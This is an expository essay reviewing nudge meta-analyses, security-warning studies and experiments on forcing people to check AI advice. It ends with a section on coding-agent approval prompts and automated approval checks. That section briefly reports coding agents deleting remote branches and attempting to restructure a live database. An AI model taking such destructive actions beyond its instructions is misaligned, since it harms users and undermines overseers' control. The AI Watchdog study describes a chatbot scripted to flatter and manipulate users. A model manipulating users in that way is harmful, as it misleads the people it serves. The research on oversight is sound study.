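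Unlike the field in Riyadh, this justification field was visible to colleagues, and a clinician could avoid filling it in by not prescribing. Few people would want to enter nonsense such as "Gjgfh" in a patient's notes under their own name. But the field appeared after the clinician had chosen an antibiotic, and most clinicians know what colleagues think of antibiotics for a cold. According to accountability theory, these conditions favour conformity over self-criticism.

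After the prompts stopped, prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while it kept falling in the control group. A year later the two groups no longer differed significantly. Prescribing also rose in the peer comparison group, but stayed significantly below the control group's. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, the researchers suggested that this effect lasted because it had not depended on prompts in the record, and because careful prescribing may have become part of doctors' professional self-image. They also warned that the effect could fade further. The peer comparison group had started about 4 points below the control group, so some of the final 5.5-point gap may have been there from the beginning.

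The decline after the justification field was removed counts against the idea that writing justifications taught clinicians a lasting rule. It doesn't show that peer comparison changed how clinicians think and the justification field did not. The field may have made clinicians think carefully each time it appeared, or it may have worked by being a nuisance, and in either case its effect could fade once it was gone.

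The persistence of lower prescribing is just as ambiguous. Clinicians in the peer comparison group may have come to believe that antibiotics are useless for colds, got used to not prescribing them, or gone on worrying about their ranking after the emails stopped. A review of trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), found that accountability and feedback reduced unnecessary prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools. That helps a clinic choose an intervention, but prescribing rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

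A trial could separate the effects of typing, finding a reason and having an audience by varying what clinicians type and who can read it. One group would type a reason that colleagues can read, and another would type one that the software deletes immediately. If both groups prescribed equally few antibiotics, the effect would come from typing or finding a reason rather than from the audience. A third group could copy a meaningless sentence of the same length, to test the effect of typing alone. The researchers would also need to check that patients with bacterial infections still received antibiotics, because clinicians who had merely become reluctant to prescribe would refuse some of these patients too.

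## Nudge and warning experiments

The emails that told clinicians how their prescribing compared with their colleagues' were a nudge, because they changed how a choice was presented without forbidding anything or altering the incentives much. Nudges are popular because they are cheap, and by 2020 more than 200 government teams worldwide were designing them. Researchers have also tested them in hundreds of experiments, but a nudge can change what people do without changing how they decide.

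### Nudges that need no thought

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. If an employer enrols all its staff in a pension unless they opt out, more of them will end up with a pension, including those who never opened the letter about it. The rise in enrolment is therefore no evidence that anyone reasoned better about pensions. Other nudges are meant to make people think, such as reminders, pauses, warnings and "active choice" forms, which have no preset answer and require people to tick yes or no.

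The largest effect in the best-known collection of nudge experiments came from a cafeteria that served larger portions of pasta. The portions were the usual size on five days and 50% larger on five others, at the same price. Customers ate more when the portions were larger. One of the cafeteria researchers objected that the study had nothing to do with nudging, according to *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), a post by Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn on their blog Data Colada.

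Defaults can also work on people who are paying attention. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones. Disclosure did not weaken the nudges and on average made them somewhat stronger, but the gain disappeared in the few studies that also had a group with no nudge. Defaults accounted for 88% of the results, nearly all of them from online or laboratory studies. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, cites work in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they were deciding automatically or deliberately. So someone who keeps a default may have thought about it and agreed, and the enrolment figures would be the same as if they hadn't thought about it.

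### How large is the average nudge?

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), which includes the pasta study, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. This d is the difference between the nudged and control groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and is unrelated to the d' of signal detection. At 0.43, about 67% of nudged people would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the nudge did nothing.

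Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that found a clear effect than one that didn't. This publication bias inflates the average published effect most when studies are small, because a small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large.

Mertens and colleagues found moderate publication bias but kept 0.43 as their main result. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. They combined several correction methods, giving more weight to those that best predicted the data.

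| Kind of nudge | Average d, uncorrected | Average d, corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |

Nudges that provide information can help only people who take it in, and the evidence that they had no average effect was strong. The evidence on nudges that change the structure of a choice was undecided. However, the paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results support. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average effect was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. They also found that effects varied considerably, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

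Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They make an exception for defaults.

Simmons and colleagues think both the original average and the corrected ones are meaningless because the studies have so little in common. Among the reminders, the largest effect came from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed. The messages had no significant effect across all 46 teenagers, but the collection included only the significant result for the 20 who were white. Averaging that result with the effect of a "dish of the day" label in a Danish canteen doesn't predict what a new reminder will do.

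*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects to the corrections that produce an average effect near zero. The models behind them assume that true effects are spread symmetrically. Since 91% of the estimates in the collection are positive, an average near zero would then mean that a large number of nudges backfired and the results were never published. But if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, the published record would look much the same without those unpublished results. Using only the positive results and correcting for selection, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.60).

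The point about symmetry is good, but 0.37 is an average of results chosen for being positive, so it would almost always be positive. Someone planning a new nudge can't use it to predict the effect, because they don't know in advance whether the nudge will be one of the successes.

### What happened when governments kept every result

Looking at trials where nobody could leave out the failures avoids much of this argument. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial that two large American nudge units had run. They excluded those that didn't fit a common measure and compared the remaining 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals.

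| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| People in a typical (median) nudge group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average gain from the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The last row helps explain the gap. A trial that can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more needs an estimate of about 4.4 points to reach significance. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the trial will be significant only when chance inflates the estimate to more than three times that. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial with no significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of publication, and found that this bias could account for the whole gap. In the published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to this bias and most of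 the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics used more face-to-face contact, while the units sent more letters and emails.

DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default, so defaults can't explain the 1.4 points. The nudges were mostly simpler wording, reminders, personal details and comparisons with other people. One, for example, was a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. An extra 1.4 people in every hundred is worth having when a letter costs almost nothing. But the trials recorded only whether people took the intended action. They can't show whether the letter made anyone weigh up the plan, or whether the people who re-enrolled were the ones who stood to gain.

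### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Pooling more studies has not settled the average effect of nudges. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27 before correction for publication bias, 0.29 under one correction, and 0.004 under another, which adjusts for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) also covered incentives and efforts to build people's skills. Its average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after.

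*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 results from 91 studies of attempts to encourage behaviour such as saving energy and recycling. After correction, the average effect was zero overall and fell from 0.05 to almost zero for information. For nudges, a separate category with only 11 results, it fell from 0.35 to 0.17, with an interval that reached zero. Without the methods that adjust for small studies, the overall evidence no longer favoured either an effect or no effect.

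How far to correct the average effect depends on why small studies find larger effects. Publication bias is one reason. Another is that researchers tend to test more intensive nudges, such as talking to someone in person, on fewer people, and those nudges may work better. If they do, a correction that attributes the whole difference to publication bias will lower the estimate too much. Even so, this can't justify the original 0.43, because the nudge units' complete records also show small effects.

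Nudges aimed at professionals can look much stronger. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) pooled 37 studies of nudges that prompted clinicians to talk with patients about what they wanted from treatment. The odds of a discussion were about four times as high with a nudge. But the likely odds ratio in a new setting ranged from 0.37, which would mean fewer discussions, to 47, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. A discussion is also itself a completed step, and counting discussions doesn't show how well clinicians conducted them.

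### Signing before or after

Many forms end with a signature confirming that the information above it is true. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) proposed moving the signature to the top, so that people would think about honesty before they had a chance to cheat. Two laboratory experiments and a field experiment at a car insurer seemed to support this. According to figures quoted by Collins in *A default of disbelief*, customers who signed at the top reported 10.25% more miles, a difference of about 2,400 miles per car. Higher mileage tends to raise premiums, so the researchers took the larger figures to be more honest. Government agencies adopted the idea.

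The finding that signing at the beginning reduces dishonesty did not hold up. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), written by a team that included all five of the original researchers, reported no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 participants, or in a large direct repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments. Data Colada then published evidence, most of it uncovered by other researchers, that the original paper's field data were fraudulent. The journal retracted that paper in September 2021. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later examined one of its laboratory experiments.

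The failed replications are a better reason than the fraud to give up on signing first, since fraud in one dataset doesn't prove the idea wrong. But they don't show whether signing helps at all. In a note on Many Co-Authors, one of the researchers points out that the direct repeat had no control condition, so it could only compare signing at the top of the form with signing at the bottom. *Collective Honesty?* compared signing at the top with not signing. Two of the 20 people who signed claimed more than they had earned, against nine of the 23 who didn't sign. The difference would not have been significant if one more signer had cheated. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven larger, preregistered studies, concludes that written oaths might reduce cheating, but only slightly.

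The laboratory experiments measured honesty because they could compare what people claimed with what they had done. The insurance experiment recorded only the miles customers reported, so even if its data had been genuine, a form that made customers round up or guess high to be safe would have counted as a success.

### Asking about accuracy

Experiments on sharing news are better suited to detecting thought, because the researchers know which headlines are true. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found that participants rated about 18% of the false headlines that suited their politics as accurate, but would have considered sharing about 37%.

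The researchers suspected that people weren't thinking about accuracy when they decided what to share. In further experiments, they asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline before the sharing task began. This widened the gap between their willingness to share true headlines and false ones. The researchers also sent a similar question to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links from two untrustworthy sites, and the average quality of the news sources those users shared afterwards improved. The Twitter result is less direct evidence because the quality ratings were for outlets, not individual stories.

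The effect is real but small. A replication of an earlier version that used headlines about Covid-19 found no effect in its first 701 participants and a small improvement once the total reached 1,583. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts cut people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group. The prompts had much less effect on true headlines, whereas a prompt that only made people wary would have reduced sharing of both.

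The memory-cue account seems to explain this. The question taught people nothing about the headlines, so it could help only those who were able to spot a false one once they thought to try. Others need more than a reminder. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested "inoculation", a short lesson in recognising emotional manipulation, in five studies with 7,286 participants. The lesson helped people notice manipulation but not tell true headlines from false, perhaps because true stories can also be written to stir emotions. A prompt to consider accuracy didn't improve discernment on its own either, but combining it with the lesson did, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

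The 2024 result is consistent with the earlier ones because it measured what people believed, while the others mostly measured what they would share. People asked to judge headlines are already thinking about accuracy, so a reminder adds little.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Computer security warnings compete for attention with whatever the user was trying to do. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues (2013) redesigned them so that users had to deal with the one piece of text that mattered, such as the name of a program's publisher. Some versions made users move the mouse across the name or type it before the button to continue would work.

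Versions that held users up in this way made them less likely to install software when the publisher looked suspicious or to grant an online game excessive permissions. Those results alone could mean only that the extra work deterred people. A further test is more convincing. After participants had learned to click through a dialog box without reading it, the researchers placed an instruction in the text that participants had been ignoring. More people noticed it when the design made them interact with that text. This comes close to a planted-error test of attention, because people can't follow an instruction they haven't read. It also resembles the hospital trial in which retyping a patient's initials worked better than clicking to confirm them.

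Those participants had little time to get used to the new designs. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured habituation over a five-day working week by scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes as they looked at repeated warnings. Attention declined over the week, although it partly recovered between days. It declined much less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

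The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Users heeded the permission warnings less often over time, but the drop was much smaller for those whose warnings varied in appearance. Habituation predicts this difference and the cost-benefit account does not, because the changes in appearance did not affect what users stood to gain or lose. The result matters for any prompt people see many times a day, including approval prompts for AI agents.

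A warning that keeps people's attention may still not help them make a good judgment. The brain scans and eye tracking measured attention, and the field experiment measured compliance. To judge a list of permissions, people have to know which ones an app could reasonably need, and a new colour or border doesn't give them that knowledge.

### Terms that nobody reads

Of all required steps, accepting a website's terms is probably the one people complete most often and with the least thought. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious new social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up option. The policy would have taken around half an hour to read at a normal speed, but students who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service would have taken another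 quarter of an hour, and those who looked at them spent an average of 51 seconds.

The researchers had planted two clauses in the terms. One allowed the company to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Almost everyone agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses.

The students hadn't read these clauses. Missing knowledge can't explain the result, because the clauses were far easier to recognise as wrong than a misread flap setting or a rare diagnosis. Skipping them was fairly sensible, since users can't negotiate the terms and have seldom suffered from ignoring them. Forcing people to scroll to the bottom before they can click "agree" would add a few seconds, but they would still face three-quarters of an hour of reading and have no way to change the terms.

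## Experiments with AI advice: can people be made to check it?

People who find a mistake in an AI's advice can reject it, whereas they can do little about a problem in a website's terms. Yet many people accept mistaken advice even when they would have chosen better alone. Showing them the AI's explanation has rarely solved this problem, so researchers have tried making people do something before accepting the advice, such as wait, give their own answer, question the AI's plan or reply to a warning.

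### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine, to AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It was wrong on a quarter of the meals, always because it had missed the main source of carbohydrates. On a plate of steak, broccoli and rice, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

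Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs:

- **Request the advice:** the AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Answer first:** participants chose without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately. One also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Another group worked without AI.

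| | No AI | Ordinary AI advice | AI advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps made people less likely to copy its mistake and more than three times as likely to remove the right ingredient. The share who made some other mistake stayed at about a quarter, so most of those who stopped copying the AI got the answer right. The steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice, and people with no AI still did far better on the same questions.

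The 49% is also a rough upper limit on what a forcing step can achieve, because the step can return people to their own judgement, but that judgement was wrong too about half the time.

The three designs did not differ significantly, but only about 44 people used each one, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The wait involved no question, so this result fits the theory that an interruption is enough. But people could study the photograph during those 30 seconds and work out their own answer, so the result doesn't show that an empty pause after the advice would help.

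### What happens when the advice is right

People with a forcing step caught more of the AI's mistakes but were no more accurate overall, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they removed the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with about 72% for people with ordinary advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that the steps reduced reliance on correct advice.

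Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong:

change in accuracy = e × G − (1 − e) × B

Here e is the AI's error rate, G is the gain in accuracy when the AI is wrong, and B is the loss when the AI is right. In the meal experiment, G was 19 percentage points and B was about 5. With e at 25%, overall accuracy rises by 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 point, which matches the table.

With the same G and B, the steps improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time, the steps would lower accuracy by about 4 points. They could still be worthwhile if copying a wrong suggestion did more than five times as much harm as departing from a right one. These figures are rough, because B comes from rounded averages and could be 3 or 7, and because people might treat a more accurate AI differently.

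The steps also made people better at telling wrong advice from right, not just more suspicious. If removing any ingredient other than the one the AI suggested counts as rejecting its advice, d', a measure of this ability, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, though both values are low. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than any group in the experiment.

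Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested delayed advice from a much more accurate AI. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, and the AI's advice was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. Three experiments compared advice shown with the photographs to advice shown later. None of the delays significantly changed overall accuracy, but they did change how people used the advice.

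In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces each, half of them with the software's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" hidden until they asked for it. They followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it, probably because people ask when they are unsure and have no firm view of their own. In the second experiment, people could ask for a score of how similar the faces were, and those who did followed the advice less often, including when it was wrong.

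In the third experiment, people answered first and saw the software's answer only if it differed from theirs. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw it from the start. They also rejected wrong answers with more confidence, but did not accept right ones with the same confidence. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but can also make people neglect good advice.

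With software this accurate, people who stick to their first answers can miss many corrections. Suppose a border officer working alone judges about 80% of pairs correctly, and the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The officer and the software would disagree on about 245 of 1,000 pairs. An officer who kept every first answer would avoid about 60 of the software's errors but miss about 185 corrections.

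It may be better to combine the officer's judgement with the algorithm's than to ask the officer to settle a disagreement between them. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Phillips and colleagues combined the similarity judgements of one trained face examiner and one algorithm, and got every answer right. The examiner still had to think about the faces, but nobody had to decide whether to trust the algorithm. This works only when the person and the algorithm can each give their judgement as a number, which rules out most reviews of AI-written text or code.

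### Warnings with and without a written reply

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to protect people when a chatbot mixes a few bad suggestions with many useful ones over a long conversation. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 messages to manipulate participants, for example by flattering them or praising the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels.

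A separate program monitored the conversation and appeared on screen as a cartoon dog. When it detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected type and prompted the participant to reconsider the message. One group could dismiss the warning, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups received no warnings but read a briefing on manipulation beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

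| Protection (30 people each) | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning with a required reply | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning did significantly better than no protection. Half of the unprotected participants chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the plain warning.

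The researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best, but people who got it followed manipulative advice 9 percentage points more often than those who could dismiss the warning. A rough 95% interval for this difference, based on the spread of the scores, runs from 1 point less often to 20 points more often. Requiring a reply may have made no difference or undone part of the warning's benefit, but it probably didn't add much.

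Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may take attention away from examining the message, though they did not test this. People could also easily fake the reply, because the program accepted any text, as the reason field in the Riyadh hospitals did.

False alarms may have made matters worse. The error counts imply that the dog barked about 13 times per person, and that about four of those warnings were about messages the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. Replying to a false alarm takes more effort than dismissing it, because people have to write about a problem that isn't there. After doing this a few times, they may stop taking the question seriously.

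It is harder to tell whether the plain warning made people more discerning, because the main measure covered only manipulative recommendations. A warning that led people to reject any advice would have looked just as effective. The chatbot also suggested choices in its harmless messages, and comparing how often each group accepted those would have shown whether the warned group was rejecting good advice too.

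Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. This is weak evidence about the groups with warnings, since they had little reason to flag a message the dog had just flagged. But those groups didn't report more manipulation in the questionnaire afterwards either. Noticing manipulation may also not be enough to resist it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who correctly realised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

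Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also found that a warning helped, making people less likely to acquire an AI's bias.

### What the step asks people to consider

A chatbot user can dismiss a warning without examining the message. Other designs try to draw attention to a particular part of the AI's work. In an experiment by de Jong and colleagues (2025), the AI gave only part of its solution and people had to work out the rest. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, this reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

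The cost-benefit account could explain this result, because a complete solution is easier to check than half of one. Similarly, people caught more errors in the largest mazes when they could see the AI's whole route. People given only part of a solution have to spend some of their effort working out what the AI could have shown them.

The AI can also ask a question instead of stating a conclusion. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether reasoning was logical when the AI asked a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback. The question has to be about the right part of the argument, so its value depends partly on the information the AI already has.

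The same issue arises in an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) on the plans that many AI tools now show before or alongside their work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps), and the corresponding drafts repeated them. Participants had to write down what, if anything, was wrong.

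Before giving this feedback, one group had to pick a step in the plan and identify the assumptions behind it. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

In the main test, people asked to consider assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and people asked to consider what might change missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no question.

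The evidence for that difference is also weaker than it looks, because the test appears to treat 285 answers as independent when they came from 95 people who each reviewed three faulty plans. Someone who reads carefully will tend to catch all three errors, so the answers provide less information than answers from 285 different people would.

A second analysis did account for repeated answers, but its results contradict the raw scores. It suggests that asking about assumptions halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with asking no question, although the group asked about assumptions had the highest raw accuracy. It also suggests that people were more accurate on tasks with planted errors, although their raw scores were lower on those tasks. The simplest explanation is that the model estimated the odds of inaccurate feedback and the researchers read them as the odds of accurate feedback.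 If so, the analysis supports asking about assumptions over asking no question (p = 0.002, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

The two questions also differed in how much help participants got. For the assumption question, an AI had written a likely assumption and a false alternative for each step in the plan, and participants could choose between them or write their own. The what-if question used a fixed template without suggestions. The assumption question may therefore have worked more by supplying relevant ideas, as the list of diagnoses did for medical students in Berlin, than by encouraging better reasoning. A fairer comparison would offer equally specific suggestions with both questions.

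People showed some signs of engaging with the questions. They had to examine the assumptions behind only one step, but on average they examined several. In separate interviews with 12 people, some who had ignored the plan went back to it and to the source material when a question made them. But a researcher was listening, as in the SLOW interviews, and that may have influenced them.

### Who benefits from a forcing step

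Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). They used four questionnaire items and split participants at the median into high and low groups. They concluded that forcing steps mainly helped the high group, and warned that such steps could widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't.

| When the AI was wrong | Low need for cognition, ordinary advice → forcing step | High need for cognition, ordinary advice → forcing step |
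|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 9% → 26% | 8% → 29% |
| Made both choices correctly | 3% → 6% | 2% → 11% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | 50% → 37% | 77% → 57% |

The evidence for a difference between the groups comes mostly from the second row, where the gain was significant in the high group but not in the low one. That doesn't show that the two gains differed significantly from each other, which would need a direct comparison. On the first row, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts (17 and 21 points).

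People who enjoy thinking copied the AI's mistakes more often than the others did, which is also surprising. This seems to be because those who enjoy it less made many more mistakes of their own, with or without a forcing step. On a short paid task, the questionnaire may partly have separated people who were trying from people who weren't.

Later evidence is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), in which 373 participants made decisions about mental health emergencies with help from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the effect of the bias on decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Ghosh and colleagues found at most a marginal link between need for cognition and accuracy.

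*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes research in which people high in need for cognition benefited more when an AI gave them explanations without recommending a decision. That design leaves the decision to the user, which probably suits people who like making decisions. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing reviewers with a personality test.

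The failure against biased advice may matter more than the personality finding. In the meal experiment, anyone who looked at the photograph could see that the AI had missed an ingredient. Biased assessments of patients may each look reasonable, and the bias may become visible only when a hospital compares the AI's recommendations across groups of patients. If so, making a reviewer think longer about one patient would not reveal it.

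### Do people know which steps help them?

Organisations often choose tools by asking the people who use them. Buçinca and colleagues reported that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Other researchers often cite this finding as a reason forcing steps are hard to adopt.

In the direct comparison, participants rated the system as more complex with a forcing step (2.95 out of 5) than with ordinary advice (2.64). But their ratings of willingness to use the system often, trust and difficulty did not differ significantly.

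The stronger claim comes from correlations. People who did well on the questions where the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. But they had just noticed its mistakes, which is a good reason to trust it less, so the correlations don't show that the effort of the forcing step put them off.

However, people who enjoy thinking showed some sign of resistance. In this high group, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with a forcing step, and willingness to make frequent use of the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither changed significantly in the low group. If the high group did benefit more from the steps, it did so despite liking them less.

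Ghosh and colleagues report a different mismatch. People who had to answer both the what-if question and the question about assumptions gave significantly higher helpfulness ratings than people who answered only one, but they did not catch significantly more planted errors than people with no question. The two questions did not differ significantly in perceived helpfulness, although the paper's summary says that people found the what-if question more helpful. The summary also says that those who answered it missed more errors than those who considered assumptions.

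The 12 people interviewed tried each question separately. Six preferred the assumption question and four preferred the what-if question. Seven thought the assumption question helped their critical thinking more, and five thought the what-if question did. These preferences roughly match the test results, but the sample is tiny.

People's ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a prompt works, though they aren't consistently wrong. More prompts can feel more helpful without improving the result, as with the SLOW checklist. A company choosing between two prompts would learn more by planting errors in the AI's advice and counting how many users catch than by surveying them.

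### What short online tasks leave unknown

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers working online, and some made little effort. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because they repeatedly chose to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate. The rest earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a small bonus for the best performers. In the chatbot experiment, participants didn't have to pay for the overpriced hotel or stay there. With higher stakes, people might check more carefully without any forcing step, so the step would have less effect.

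Professionals can be misled by bad advice too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosing with an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, even when the model was wrong. But results from volunteers may understate or overstate how much forcing functions help professionals. Doctors have better judgement to fall back on than volunteers guessing about carbohydrates, so making them answer first could help more. However, they also face more interruptions, and *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, linking this to alert fatigue among physicians.

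The experiments also made errors unusually common. The AI was wrong about one meal in four and three writing plans in five, and it tried to manipulate people in more than a third of its messages. Even the face-matching software was wrong about one pair in 13. On the cost-benefit account, a reviewer whose AI is wrong once in a thousand cases has much less reason to check its advice. None of these experiments shows whether a forcing step would still work for that reviewer.

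Participants also used the steps only briefly. Each person answered 13 questions with each design in the meal experiment and reviewed five plans in the writing experiment. A question that makes people think at first may get a stock reply after hundreds of plans. The catheter alert in Singapore got stock replies after far fewer uses than that.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. This would save time and might slow habituation. But it would not help people catch errors that the AI makes with confidence, which may be the ones that most need a human check.

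A pause or question that appears only with an AI's suggestion also can't help when the AI makes no suggestion. If an AI reading a scan misses a tumour and raises no alert, the doctor has nothing to question. The article on psychologists calls it an omission error when someone fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them. Making people record their own answer for every case could catch these errors.

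People may also rely on an AI before there is any advice to check. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reports on experiments by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who call the habit of handing one's reasoning over to an AI "cognitive surrender". They also studied how time pressure and incentives affect it. One of them, Steven Shaw, told PsyPost that people often let AI "structure their thoughts, explanations, and decisions" (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

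In the meal experiment, the researchers set the question and listed the possible answers. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cut a company's costs may also let it decide which costs to consider. A user who only has to approve each item on the chatbot's list could check every one carefully and still miss a cost that the list leaves out. They might think of that cost if they had to write their own answer before seeing the list.

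## Approval logs and planted errors in AI oversight

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on someone's computer by reading and editing files and running commands. Before an action that could do damage, it shows the programmer an approval prompt, usually the text of a command with a choice of yes or no. Programmers sometimes answer hundreds of these prompts a day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives examples of what can go wrong. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote server. Another tried to restructure a live database.

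### What an approval rate can show

That article reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%, and the company thinks many users are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it because most requests are safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic has also built an automated check that can approve or block commands in the user's place. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It therefore approved 99.6%, a larger share than users do, which shows that a high approval rate can occur without fatigue.

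The approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Many of the rules allow any Python script, so some of the riskiest commands run without a prompt.

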